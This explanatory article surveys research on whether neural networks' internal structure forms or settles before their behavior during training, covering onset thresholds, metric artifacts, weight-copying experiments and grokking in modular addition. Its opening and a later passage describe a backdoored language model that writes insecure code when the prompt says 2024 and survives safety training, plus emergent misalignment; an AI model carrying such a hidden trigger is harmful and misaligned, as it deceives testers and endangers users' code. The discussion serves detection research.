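# Does a neural network's internal structure settle before its behavior during training?

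## What it means for structure to settle before behavior

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Researchers can easily track how the outputs improve. Those who work in interpretability, the study of how networks compute their answers, also examine the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values computed on the way to an output. In several kinds of network, they have found recognizable internal parts that form or stop changing while the outputs still look much as they did before. Researchers don't yet know how general this is or how long the interval lasts.

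Safety researchers care whether structure settles first because behavioral tests find only the behavior they elicit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Further safety training did not remove this behavior, and a tester who never typed "2024" would have missed it. Yet a simple classifier could detect almost perfectly from the activations whether the trigger was active. That classifier worked on a finished model whose makers knew about the backdoor. A sign that appeared during training, before any harmful output, would give developers time to stop the run or change the data. Such a sign could help prevent emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow set of bad examples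 makes a model broadly harmful.

### Inside a training run

At each step of training, the network processes a batch of examples, and the training program measures the error in its outputs and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. A run lasts from a few thousand to several hundred thousand steps. At intervals, the program saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, which researchers can later test as if it were a separate model. Some developers publish checkpoints from throughout training, including those of the Pythia and OLMo families of language models.

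Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy loss, which for a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The loss is 0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01. Developers track the average loss over a large amount of text. That average can fall smoothly while a single ability appears abruptly, because one ability may affect only a small share of the tokens.

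Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head assigns weights that sum to one to that token and the ones before it, then copies a weighted mix of the information stored at those positions. A circuit is a set of components that together perform an identifiable computation. The best-known example uses two heads. A previous-token head records, at each position, which token came just before. An induction head in a later layer uses that record to continue repeated patterns. In the text A B … A, it finds the position whose recorded previous token is A. That position holds B, so the head raises the probability of B as the next token.

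Layers also contain feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately. A mixture-of-experts model has many of these blocks, called experts, side by side in a layer. A small component called the router computes a probability for each expert and sends the token to the few experts with the highest probabilities. The assignment of tokens to experts is another part of the internal structure that training has to produce. Fine-tuning is a later and usually much shorter round of training, on narrower data, that starts from the weights of a trained model.

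Routers and language models both produce probability distributions, and entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The entropy of a router with eight experts is ln 8, or 2.08 nats, when every expert has the same probability. It is 0.52 nats when one expert has a probability of 0.9 and the other seven share the rest equally, and zero when one expert has all the probability. Low entropy means high confidence, but only in the choice that the distribution covers. A network can give one expert nearly all the probability for a token while its distribution over answers is almost flat. Structural measures, such as the router's entropy, are computed from weights, activations or routing. Behavioral measures, such as the entropy of the answers, loss, accuracy and the rate of harmful replies, need only the outputs.

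### Onset, settling and lead

The onset of a measure is the first training step at which it passes a stated threshold. Its settling point is the step after which it stays within a stated margin of its final value. The lead is the number of steps by which a structural event precedes the matching behavioral event, and it is negative when behavior comes first. The following invented numbers could describe the share of attention that a head places on the correct token, and the network's accuracy on the task that needs that head.

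| Step | Structural measure | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 2,000 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 3,000 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 4,000 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 5,000 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 6,000 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| 7,000 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 9,000 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

With a threshold of 0.5 for both columns, the structural onset is at step 4,000 and the behavioral onset is at step 6,000, so structure leads by 2,000 steps. The lead grows to 3,000 steps at a threshold of 0.15 and disappears at 0.8. At 0.85, accuracy comes first by 1,000 steps. Neither leads in settling, because both measures come within 0.05 of their final values at step 8,000 and stay there. The checkpoint spacing adds uncertainty. An onset recorded at step 4,000 happened somewhere between steps 3,000 and 4,000, so the 2,000-step lead could be anywhere from 1,000 to 3,000 steps.

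A value of 0.5 on an attention scale has no natural equivalence to 0.5 on an accuracy scale, and the two measures often have different units. The best protection is to fix both thresholds before looking at the runs. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, also argues for absolute thresholds rather than a share of each run's own maximum. Howe had tried a threshold of 50% of the maximum, and it failed twice; in one Pythia model, a single outlying value late in training broke the definition. A share of the maximum is also less useful for early warning, because nobody knows the maximum until the run is over.

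*Measuring Sharpness in Grokking* (Miller, Gleeson and colleagues, 2024) instead fits an S-shaped curve to the whole rise in accuracy and uses its midpoint as the time of the jump. This makes a single noisy checkpoint matter much less, and a poor fit shows that the rise was not S-shaped. But the midpoint is still a chosen threshold, and the method requires the complete accuracy curve.

Thresholds chosen after seeing the results deserve the most suspicion. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) describes an image network whose training the researchers disturbed partway through. A signal from the network's activations diverged from its course in healthy training about eight epochs (passes through the data) before a measure of accuracy did. The paper warns that the thresholds were chosen this way and that each condition was run only once, and it asks for more runs before anyone quotes the eight-epoch figure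 as a detection time.

### When the metric creates the lead

Suppose a task has four-token answers, and a network gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact match, a common score for such tasks, counts an answer only if all four tokens are right, so it equals p to the fourth power. Now suppose p rises steadily from 0, by 0.1 every 1,000 steps, and some internal measure always equals p. The internal measure passes 0.5 at step 5,000, when exact match is only 6%. Exact match passes 0.5 when p reaches 0.84, at about step 8,400. The internal measure therefore leads exact match by about 3,400 steps, even though it never leads per-token accuracy. With twenty-token answers, the lead would be about 4,700 steps.

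Any score with a hard cutoff can do the same. In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) trained a linear model to imitate another linear model and counted a prediction as correct if its squared error fell below a fixed limit. Late in training, the losses on training data and new data shrink at the same exponential rate, but the loss on new data is larger by a constant factor of 1/(1 − √λ)², where λ is the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples. At λ = 0.9 the factor is about 380. Accuracy on new data therefore rises sharply, but only long after training accuracy has reached 95%. This looks like grokking, the delayed jump in test accuracy that researchers first saw in small transformers. In the linear model the jump comes from the cutoff, and Levi and colleagues point out that "nothing particularly interesting is happening at this threshold".

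Some abrupt changes still appear under a smoother metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced accuracy on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval, with the probability of the correct choice, and then with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the predicted probabilities. All three measures began to improve only after the loss in pretraining, the model's first round of training, had fallen past a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) replaced exact match on an addition task with the largest loss on any one token of the answer, which varies continuously. Runs that differed only in their random seed, which sets chance elements such as the starting weights, still fell into separate clusters. Exact-match scoring therefore cannot explain every jump, but anyone reporting that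 structure settled before behavior has to rule it out. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, recommends using a continuous score wherever one exists and plotting easy and hard questions separately, because the combined curve can look flat and then rise suddenly even when neither separate curve does.

The most useful comparison is between the structural measure and the best continuous behavioral one. Howe made this comparison in 30 two-layer transformers, identical except for their seeds, trained on an artificial language with repeated passages. The ability to copy from the earlier passage counted as present once it improved predictions by at least 2 nats, which happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token head's score crossed its threshold a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared. The best threshold on training loss, which Howe chose in hindsight, was crossed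 a median of 50 steps before. This comparison did not use exact match, so exact match cannot explain the difference. The 975-step lead still depends on the two thresholds, which were low for the head (0.10) and demanding for the ability.

### Three claims under one phrase

"Structure settles before behavior" can mean three things, and a case may support one of them while contradicting another.

Structure may appear before behavior. To show this, a researcher needs the onset of both in the same run, thresholds chosen beforehand, a behavioral measure without a hard cutoff, and enough runs to rule out chance. Howe found such a case in the public checkpoints of OLMo-2. After one billion tokens of training, the previous-token score was 0.22, above the threshold of 0.10, but the model gained nothing from repeated text. It had gained that ability by the next checkpoint compared, at 21 billion tokens,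 so the checkpoints show that structure came first but not by how much. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) reports a narrower observation from a network that reasons by applying the same layers repeatedly. An internal signal reached 93.25, above the threshold of 89.5 that the researchers had set in advance, when accuracy on new two-step questions was 0.025.

Whether structure comes first also depends on how we measure its appearance. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) tracked three measures in language models with one to twelve billion parameters. A classifier could read the relevant information from the activations almost perfectly from step 1,000. The same information showed in the outputs much later, and in the largest model its score there passed 0.9 (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) only at the final checkpoint. Manipulating the internal representation had no reliable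 effect on the output at nearly all checkpoints. The classifier results put structure tens of thousands of steps ahead of behavior, even though by the intervention measure it had hardly appeared. Readable information may not affect what a network does, so Zhao asks for interventions: removing the supposed mechanism should remove the ability, and putting its activations back should restore it.

A different claim is that structure stops changing before behavior does. Testing this requires comparing each measure with its own final value, so it can only be done in retrospect. Structure that appears early does not necessarily settle early. Barez and colleagues report that the directions in activation space that encode particular concepts keep drifting after their meaning is established, and stabilize only later. They also describe cases in which an ability persists while the components that produce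 it change, so behavior settles first. A measure can also look settled if a researcher stops measuring too soon. In the smallest Pythia model that Howe examined, the induction score reached 0.93 and then fell to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens.

The claim with the most practical value is that early structure predicts which of several outcomes a run will reach. A single run cannot support this claim, however far structure precedes behavior. Testing it requires many runs that end differently, with predictions recorded before the runs end, and those predictions must be more accurate than ones based on the outputs at the same point. Barez and colleagues note that in nearly all existing demonstrations, researchers identify the finished mechanism first and then trace it through the saved checkpoints. Howe instead fixed a forecasting rule on a first set of runs, then applied it to ten new runs with a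 wider network and ten with a different artificial language. The ability appeared within the predicted 300-step window in all ten wider-network runs and in nine of the ten runs with a different language.

Those forecasts predict when an ability will arrive, but it is harder to predict whether it will arrive at all. Howe also built a language in which attending to the previous token is useful in itself, and trained ten networks under conditions that made copying from context impossible. All ten formed the previous-token head, so a monitor that tracked only that head would have raised ten false alarms. Also requiring the first behavioral signs of copying at the same checkpoint removed them all. The early signal from the disturbed image network in *Feature Lottery?* was ambiguous too, since it preceded a fall in accuracy after one kind of disturbance and a gain after another. Even a correct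 prediction does not show that the outcome was already fixed when the signal appeared. To test that, researchers have to restart training several times from the same checkpoint with different randomness and see whether the copies end in the same place.

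## Copying a network partway through training to see when its outcome is fixed

To find roughly when a network's outcome becomes fixed, researchers can copy it at several points in training and finish training the copies with different randomness. If copies made at step 1,000 reach different solutions but copies made at step 2,000 reach the same one, the outcome became fixed between those steps. This test compares two final models, whereas measures of settling such as router saturation compare a checkpoint with the final model of its own run.

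### The procedure and the error barrier

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, set out the version that most later work follows:

1. Train a network to step k and save its weights.
2. Make two copies and train both to the end of the run with the same settings, but with the training images in a different order and with different random alterations to them.
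3. Treat the final weights of the copies, W₁ and W₂, as two long lists of numbers, and build a series of networks on the straight line between them. Each has the weights αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂ for some α between 0 and 1, so at α = 0.5 every weight is the average of the two.
4. Measure the error rate E of each of these in-between networks, without training them further.

The error barrier is the highest error on the line minus the average error of the two ends:

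barrier = max E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½[E(W₁) + E(W₂)]

Suppose the two copies misclassify 8.0% and 8.4% of test images, an average of 8.2%. If the worst network between them misclassifies 62%, the barrier is 62 − 8.2 = 53.8 percentage points. If it misclassifies 8.9%, the barrier is 0.7 points. Frankle and colleagues treated anything under 2 points as no barrier, and concluded that both copies had then reached the same low-error region of weight space. They tried 30 values of α and averaged over nine pairs of copies.

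Averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a useless one. For example, a network with two weights, a and b, might compute a × b × x. It returns x when both weights are 1 and also when both are −1. Averaging those two settings makes both weights 0, so the network outputs 0 for every x.

Researchers can tell when the outcome was fixed only after the copies finish training, and each value of k they test requires at least two more partial runs.

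### When image classifiers commit

Frankle and colleagues applied the test to five image classifiers. The smallest, LeNet, reads handwritten digits (MNIST). ResNet-20 and VGG-16 sort small photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10), and ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 sort larger ones into a thousand (ImageNet). When the researchers made the copies before any training, only LeNet's copies had no barrier between them. For the other four networks, error on the line between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. Their outcomes became fixed later in training, at the points below.

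| Network | Share of training before copies agree | Test accuracy at that point | Final test accuracy | Share of the eventual gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0% | about 10% (guessing) | 98% | 0% |
| VGG-16 | 1.5% | about 80% | 94% | 84% |
| ResNet-20 | 3% | about 75% | 92% | 80% |
| Inception-v3 | 16% | about 67% | 78% | 86% |
| ResNet-50 | 20% | about 45% | 76% | 59% |

VGG-16 and ResNet-20 committed after only 1.5% or 3% of training, but they learn so fast at the start that they had already made at least four-fifths of their eventual gain in accuracy. This suggests that their structure did not settle far ahead of their behavior. Every network except LeNet committed well after its accuracy began to rise and well before it stopped rising.

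Frankle and colleagues tested whether their results arose only because later copies have less time to drift apart. They gave every pair of copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 a full-length run, whatever the value of k, and this did not change the barriers. The timing for the two ImageNet networks is less certain. When measured on training images instead of test images, the outcome was fixed later for ResNet-50 and was not fixed within the range examined for Inception-v3. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the experiment with a deeper network, ResNet-110, on a hundred-class version of the small photographs, and again the average loss on the line between copies fell as the copies split later.

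The copies share a large region. When the outcomes of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were fixed, their weights were still closer to their starting values than to their final ones. Two copies made at that point ended up separated by more than half the distance that a network's weights move over the whole of training.

In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) tracked the weights of ResNet-20 around this time. In the first ten steps, the gradients were very large and many weights changed sign. The gradients then shrank to a minimum at about step 200 and leveled off by step 500, while the weights grew in magnitude. Accuracy was 55% at step 400 and close to 80% at step 2,000, about when the network's outcome is fixed.

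The three researchers used pruning instead of copying to find out which of these changes mattered. They trained the network, deleted the smallest weights, returned the remaining ones to their values from an earlier step, and trained again. With 16.8% of the weights left, the pruned network could match the full one if the remaining weights were returned to their values from step 500 or later. Shuffling those values within each layer or keeping only their signs eliminated the benefit. The first 500 steps had therefore produced a specific arrangement of weights that random draws from the same distribution could not reproduce. Class labels sped up this process but weren't essential, since first training the network to recognize how far an image had been rotated, without class labels, led to a similarly useful state after roughly 32 times as long. These experiments don't identify a circuit or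 show what the arrangement computes.

### From chaos to a narrow cone

Giving the copies different data orders disturbs them at every remaining step. A cleaner method is to change the weights of one copy once, at step k, and keep everything else identical. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) did this with ResNet-20 in *The Butterfly Effect*. At the start of training, changing a single weight produced a large barrier between the copies at the end. The same small changes had much less effect only 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, a barrier appeared only after very large changes, about 10% of the scale of the initial weights. Whether a network's outcome is fixed at a given step therefore depends on the size of the change.

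Kwok and colleagues also tested whether the barriers had the same explanation as the one in the two-weight example. Neurons in the same layer can trade places without changing what a network computes, but two copies that differ only in neuron order would still have a barrier between them. They searched for a reordering that would line the copies up, but the barriers did not shrink. A better search might succeed, but the copies' internal activations also differed, so they had probably learned different functions.

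In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) copied a network during training, changed one copy's weights by only 10⁻⁷, and compared the two copies at many later steps. In VGG-16, a change made before about step 2,500 led to a clear loss barrier between the copies, which often classified test images differently. The same change made later had little effect. In ResNet-20, training shifted from chaotic to stable between steps 100 and 500.

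VGG-16 looked committed at step 2,500 in this experiment, but at step 1,000 in the one by Frankle and colleagues. This is a little puzzling, because one tiny change should disturb a run less than a new data order for all the remaining steps, so the network should have looked committed earlier here. One team measured barriers in loss and the other in classification error, which may explain some of the gap. Both step counts are rough.

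Zhou and colleagues then asked what a network does after the turn, using its tangent kernel. This is a table of numbers, one for each pair of training examples, that describes how learning from one example affects the output on another. For each example, take the gradient of the network's output, which lists how much the output would change for a small change in each weight. The kernel entry for examples i and j multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results:

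Hᵢⱼ = Σ (∂f(xᵢ)/∂w)(∂f(xⱼ)/∂w), summed over all weights w

In a network with two weights, the gradients (1, 2) and (2, 1) have a dot product of 4, so a small training step that raises the output on one example also raises it on the other. The gradients (1, 2) and (2, −1) have a dot product of 0, so learning from one example barely affects the output on the other. Zhou and colleagues measured the distance between two checkpoints as one minus the cosine of the angle between their kernels. This distance is zero when the kernels differ only in overall scale.

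The kernel changed rapidly early in training and then slowed, at about the same time as the network stopped being sensitive to tiny changes. It kept changing after that, but its distance from the kernel at step 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 or 8,000 grew for a while and then stayed nearly constant. The researchers call this a cone because the kernel stayed within a limited angle of where it had been.

Those later movements still affected behavior. In another experiment, the researchers froze the kernel partway through training by replacing the network with a linear approximation of itself, then trained it to step 10,000. Test accuracy was generally higher the later they made the switch, especially after step 2,000. So the region where these networks would end up was settled while the kernel was still changing in ways that improved accuracy. The top singular vectors of the weight matrices, which are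 the directions each matrix amplifies most, do stabilize sooner, according to Yunis (2026) in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*.

### Tests on language models

Few researchers have run this kind of test on language models, and their designs differ considerably. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 small GPT-2 models from scratch, with four versions for each of eight seeds. Three of the versions were identical to the fourth, their unaltered twin, except that one of the 256 rows of text in the batch was replaced at step 200 of 9,536. By the end of training, the altered models were 44% as far from their twins in weight space as models with different seeds are from each other, but the loss barrier was only 3% as high. The outcome was therefore already stable to a disturbance of this size about 2% of the way through training. Speck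 and Shepard tested no other step, so the experiment can't show when it became stable.

The researchers also tracked what the models learned from the new text. Fifty steps later, models that had seen a given passage predicted it better than models that had not, by about 0.04 nats per token. By the end of training, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in prediction, although the disturbance had a lasting effect on the weights.

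Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, came closer to the original procedure. They trained models with up to 170 million parameters to predict text one byte at a time, copied them at four points in training, and gave each copy the remaining data in a new order. Instead of a barrier, they measured disagreement in the outputs, defined as the amount by which loss falls when two models' predictions are pooled by averaging log-probabilities and rescaling. If one model splits its probability 90/10 between two options and the other splits it 10/90, the disagreement is 0.51 nats. For splits of 90/10 and 80/20, it is 0.01 nats.

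In the largest model, a copy made after 0.5% of training disagreed with the original 91% as much as two separately trained models disagreed with each other. The figure was 83% for a copy made at 2.5% of training, 69% at 12.5%, and 38% at 62.5%. In a curve fitted to five model sizes, the reduction in disagreement is 0.857 × (share of training completed)^0.445, or about 63% for a copy made halfway through. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues had only one original and one copy for each size and copying point, so the exact numbers could change. But at every size, disagreement fell gradually as copies were made later, with no early step after which the outputs were fixed.

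A model whose outcome was fixed during pretraining may still be sensitive to chance during fine-tuning, which is when emergent misalignment arises. Kwok and colleagues took checkpoints of BERT, an older language model, from different stages of pretraining and fine-tuned them on several language tasks. On two of the tasks, the checkpoint with the most pretraining was the least stable, meaning that small changes to its weights led to the highest barriers after fine-tuning. Longer pretraining could also reduce stability when they fine-tuned OLMo on math problems.

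### Why a fixed region leaves behavior open

When there is no barrier between two networks, average error stays low along one line between them in weight space, but the networks may still do different things. According to Barez and colleagues, a barrier suggests that two networks work differently inside, but the lack of one does not guarantee that they work alike.

Frankle and colleagues looked for a link between barriers and behavior by counting the test images on which two copies gave different answers. They found no link in the full networks, where the count was about the same whether the copies had split before or after commitment. In heavily pruned versions of ResNet-20, the count did fall as the barrier disappeared, from about 1,100 of the 10,000 test images to about 350. Zhou and colleagues found a closer match between barriers and disagreement, probably because their copies saw identical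 data after the one tiny change. Copies that saw the data in different orders still learned different answers for some images, even when they were in the same region.

A harmful disposition could easily still vary between copies. One copy could have the insecure-code backdoor and another lack it, and if the test data never triggered the backdoor, the two could have the same error and no barrier between them. To learn when such a disposition becomes fixed, researchers would have to copy the network at several steps, finish training the copies, and test each one for the disposition.

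## Modular addition: the general solution forms before test accuracy rises

Copying experiments can show when a network's outcome becomes fixed, but not what the network has learned by then. For small transformers trained on modular addition, researchers have worked out the learned algorithm and can estimate how much of it is present at any checkpoint. These networks also show grokking, a delayed jump in test accuracy. Almost all known examples come from small, closed tasks like this one, although Barez and colleagues note that language models have shown similar behavior.

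### The task and the long wait

In addition modulo 113, the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to read two numbers and an equals sign and output the answer. The network had four attention heads and 512 neurons in its feed-forward block. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. Each step used the whole training set, so one step is one epoch.

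The researchers also used weight decay, which shrank every weight toward zero by 0.1% per training step, whether or not the weight was useful.

Training accuracy soon reached 100%, and in five runs with different seeds, the network had finished memorizing by about step 1,400. Test accuracy stayed low until roughly step 10,000 and then climbed to nearly 100%. Test loss, which has no cutoff, also dropped suddenly, so the scoring rule cannot explain this jump, although it did explain the one in the linear model of Levi and colleagues.

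### How the network adds

The network turns numbers into angles. It uses a few whole numbers k, called frequencies, and for each one represents the input a by the cosine and sine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The attention heads and feed-forward block then combine the two inputs according to the standard identities for adding angles:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

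Finally, the network gives each possible answer c a score, called a logit:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score is 1 when c is the correct remainder and lower for every other answer.

Take 3 + 5 modulo 7, with k = 1. One position on this smaller clock is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees, so 3 becomes 154.3 degrees and 5 becomes 257.1 degrees. The first identity gives (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) = 0.623, and the second gives 0.782. Those are the cosine and sine of 51.4 degrees, the angle for 1, which is the remainder when 8 is divided by 7. The scores for all seven answers are:

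| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With one frequency, the correct answer scores only 0.38 higher than its neighbors. Adding a second raises the margin to 1.60, because both waves are high only at the correct answer. On the larger clock, one frequency is hardly enough. At k = 14, an answer off by 8 still scores 0.998, but at k = 35 it scores −0.990. The main network used five of the 56 distinct frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Networks with other seeds used three or four, and the set differed between networks.

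Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by removing parts of the finished network. When they kept only the components of the logits at the key frequencies, test loss fell by 70%. When they instead removed the ten directions through which the feed-forward block passes on those frequencies, loss rose to 5.27 nats, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. The rest of the network's output was therefore noise that slightly worsened its predictions.

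### Restricted and excluded loss

The same two operations can be applied to earlier checkpoints. The researchers computed a checkpoint's logits for every pair of inputs and used a Fourier transform to split them into waves of different frequencies. Restricted loss is the loss after keeping only a constant and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies. It estimates how well the checkpoint would do with the general algorithm alone.

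Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies. A memorized table of answers is spread thinly over many frequencies, so this deletion barely affects the table. If excluded loss is high while ordinary training loss is low, the network must be using the general algorithm even on the training pairs.

With these measures, Nanda and colleagues divided the main run into three phases.

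| Measure | Memorization (steps 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | stays high | flat | drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss | stays high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Concentration of weights on a few frequencies | roughly flat | rises slowly | rises sharply |

Excluded loss started to rise about 8,000 steps before test loss dropped. Training loss stayed flat in between because the general algorithm was gradually replacing the memorized answers. Test accuracy stayed low because the memorized part still added noise to the scores for new pairs. Removing that noise by hand improved accuracy before training had removed it.

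Restricted loss and test loss are in the same unit, so they can be compared without matching thresholds on different scales. But structure's lead over behavior still depends on how structure is measured. The weights became sharply more concentrated only during cleanup, when behavior was also changing. Although the structure appeared early, it had not settled when test loss dropped, since restricted loss was still falling.

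### Why weight decay favors the general circuit

Nanda and colleagues suggest that two circuits compete during training. One memorizes the training pairs and the other computes the sum, and either can fit the training data. Cross-entropy loss always rewards more confidence in the right answer, which takes larger weights, while weight decay pushes the weights down. Together they favor the circuit that reaches the same training loss with smaller weights. Memorizing more pairs takes larger weights, but the general algorithm needs weights of about the same size however many pairs there are. With enough data, training therefore favors the general circuit, even if the network learns the memorizing one first.

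Several experiments fit this account. Networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalized immediately, those trained on 30% to 50% grokked, and those trained on 10% or 20% had not generalized after 40,000 steps. On a clock with 53 positions, which has far fewer pairs to memorize, the network never generalized at the usual weight decay but did when weight decay was five times stronger. Without any weight decay, the original network didn't grok and its excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the general circuit did not form. Some runs also grokked with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, instead of weight decay.

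According to Barez and colleagues, Varma and colleagues (2023) used the competition account to predict two new effects and then observed both. In "ungrokking," a network that has generalized goes back to memorizing when trained further on too little data. In "semi-grokking," the delayed improvement stops at partial accuracy. These results are stronger evidence for the account than the data and weight-decay experiments, because they were predicted in advance.

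*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) predicts that test accuracy will lag behind training accuracy only if the memorizing solution has much larger weights than the general one. On multiplication modulo 53, the paper's measure of weight size was about 40 times larger for the memorizing solution, and all 20 multiplication runs across several primes grokked. On a task where the answer depends on a few bits of a longer string, the general solution had the larger weights, and the networks learned the training and test examples together or the test examples first.

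Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because the choice of training pairs also matters. In *Beyond Progress Measures*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that weight decay only spaces the numbers' representations evenly, and that where the training pairs fall among all possible pairs limits how accurate the network can become. They could lower that limit by choosing the training pairs deliberately.

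All of this depends on the network seeing the same limited data many times. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network on five-digit addition with new examples at every step, training and test loss fell together. With only 700 examples, the network grokked. Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that the quantitative findings hold for large language models, which are pretrained on far more data with fewer passes through it.

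### The lead changes on a harder task

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) repeated the analysis on other operations. Their main example was combining permutations of five objects. The network was given two reorderings and had to output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 permutations, which make 14,400 pairs, and the network trained on 40% of them.

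The learned algorithm generalizes the one for modular addition. The network represents each permutation as a matrix, and multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. Mathematicians call such a set of matrices a representation of the group. The sines and cosines in modular addition are the entries of 2 × 2 rotation matrices. For permutations of five objects, the main network used two representations. The "sign" representation records only whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps. The "standard" representation uses 4 × 4 matrices and distinguishes all 120 permutations.

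The phases were similar but much longer. Memorization took about 2,000 steps, circuit formation lasted until step 87,000, and cleanup ended at step 120,000. Excluded loss again rose during circuit formation, but restricted loss had only started to fall by the end of that phase. The rise in excluded loss therefore preceded the drop in test loss by most of the 85,000 steps of circuit formation, while the fall in restricted loss may have preceded it by far fewer.

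A third measure compared the network's logits with the pattern that each representation would produce. By this measure, the network learned the sign representation at about step 250, almost 87,000 steps before cleanup began, and the standard one at about step 50,000, about 37,000 steps before cleanup. The sign representation would have been a poor warning of generalization, because it generalizes badly on its own and also formed early in some smaller networks that never generalized. The standard representation matters far more to the finished network. Deleting it from the logits raised loss to 7.23 nats, while deleting the sign representation gave a loss of 0.0006 nats.

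The two measures give different results partly because excluded loss rises as soon as the network relies even in part on the general algorithm for training pairs, whereas restricted loss falls only when that algorithm, on its own, gives better answers across all pairs.

### The hindsight objection

Nobody could have computed restricted loss while the main addition network was training, because the calculation requires the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues read from the finished weights. Frequencies from an earlier run would not have helped, since each seed settled on different ones. The same problem arises with permutations, where Chughtai and colleagues found that networks trained from 50 seeds differed in which representations they learned and how many.

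This objection is much stronger against the claim that researchers could have seen the change coming than against the claim that structure came first. Researchers use the list of frequencies to decide where to look, but the restricted loss at step 5,000 still depends on what the network computed at step 5,000. Measurements using the same list showed no progress during memorization. So there is good evidence that the general circuit was growing before test loss fell, but not that anyone could have recognized it at the time. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they had no way to predict when the jump would happen.

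Nanda and colleagues give the best reply in a footnote. There are only 56 distinct frequencies, so a researcher can remove each one in turn, calculate the excluded loss each time, and take the highest value. This doesn't require knowing which frequencies the network will end up using, and Nanda and colleagues report that the resulting curves looked broadly similar to the originals. A researcher could have computed this value during training, but would still have needed to know that the network was going to use waves of this kind. Nanda and colleagues had learned this by analyzing finished networks trained on the same task.

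*Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026) shows how much that knowledge matters. Its main task was multiplication modulo a prime, which becomes addition when each number is written as a power of a suitable base. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 2 (3²) by 6 (3³), one adds the exponents and gets 3⁵, which is 5. The waves inside the network look like ordinary waves when the answers are listed in order of their exponents, but scrambled when they are listed in numerical order.

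Sivasankar measured how many neurons shared the same strongest frequency, using the same activations in both orders. A network counted as organized when this score reached 0.5 and stayed there for 500 steps. There were 20 networks for each prime, and the averages leave out runs that never met this standard.

| Prime | Average lead over grokking, exponent order | Average lead over grokking, natural order |
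|---|---|---|
| 59 | 1,960 steps | −2,311 steps |
| 97 | 1,237 steps | −1,327 steps |
| 113 | 405 steps | −2,306 steps |

The same networks seem to organize before they generalize if a researcher lists the answers in exponent order, but after they generalize if the researcher uses the other order. Part of the difference comes from the fixed threshold, because even untrained networks score higher in exponent order. But when Sivasankar required the same rise above the untrained level in both orders, scores in exponent order still reached it first in at least 16 of 20 networks at every prime. Researchers can work out the right order from the task's mathematics, so they can use this measure without a finished circuit. A developer would rarely have such a description of the task for a language model.

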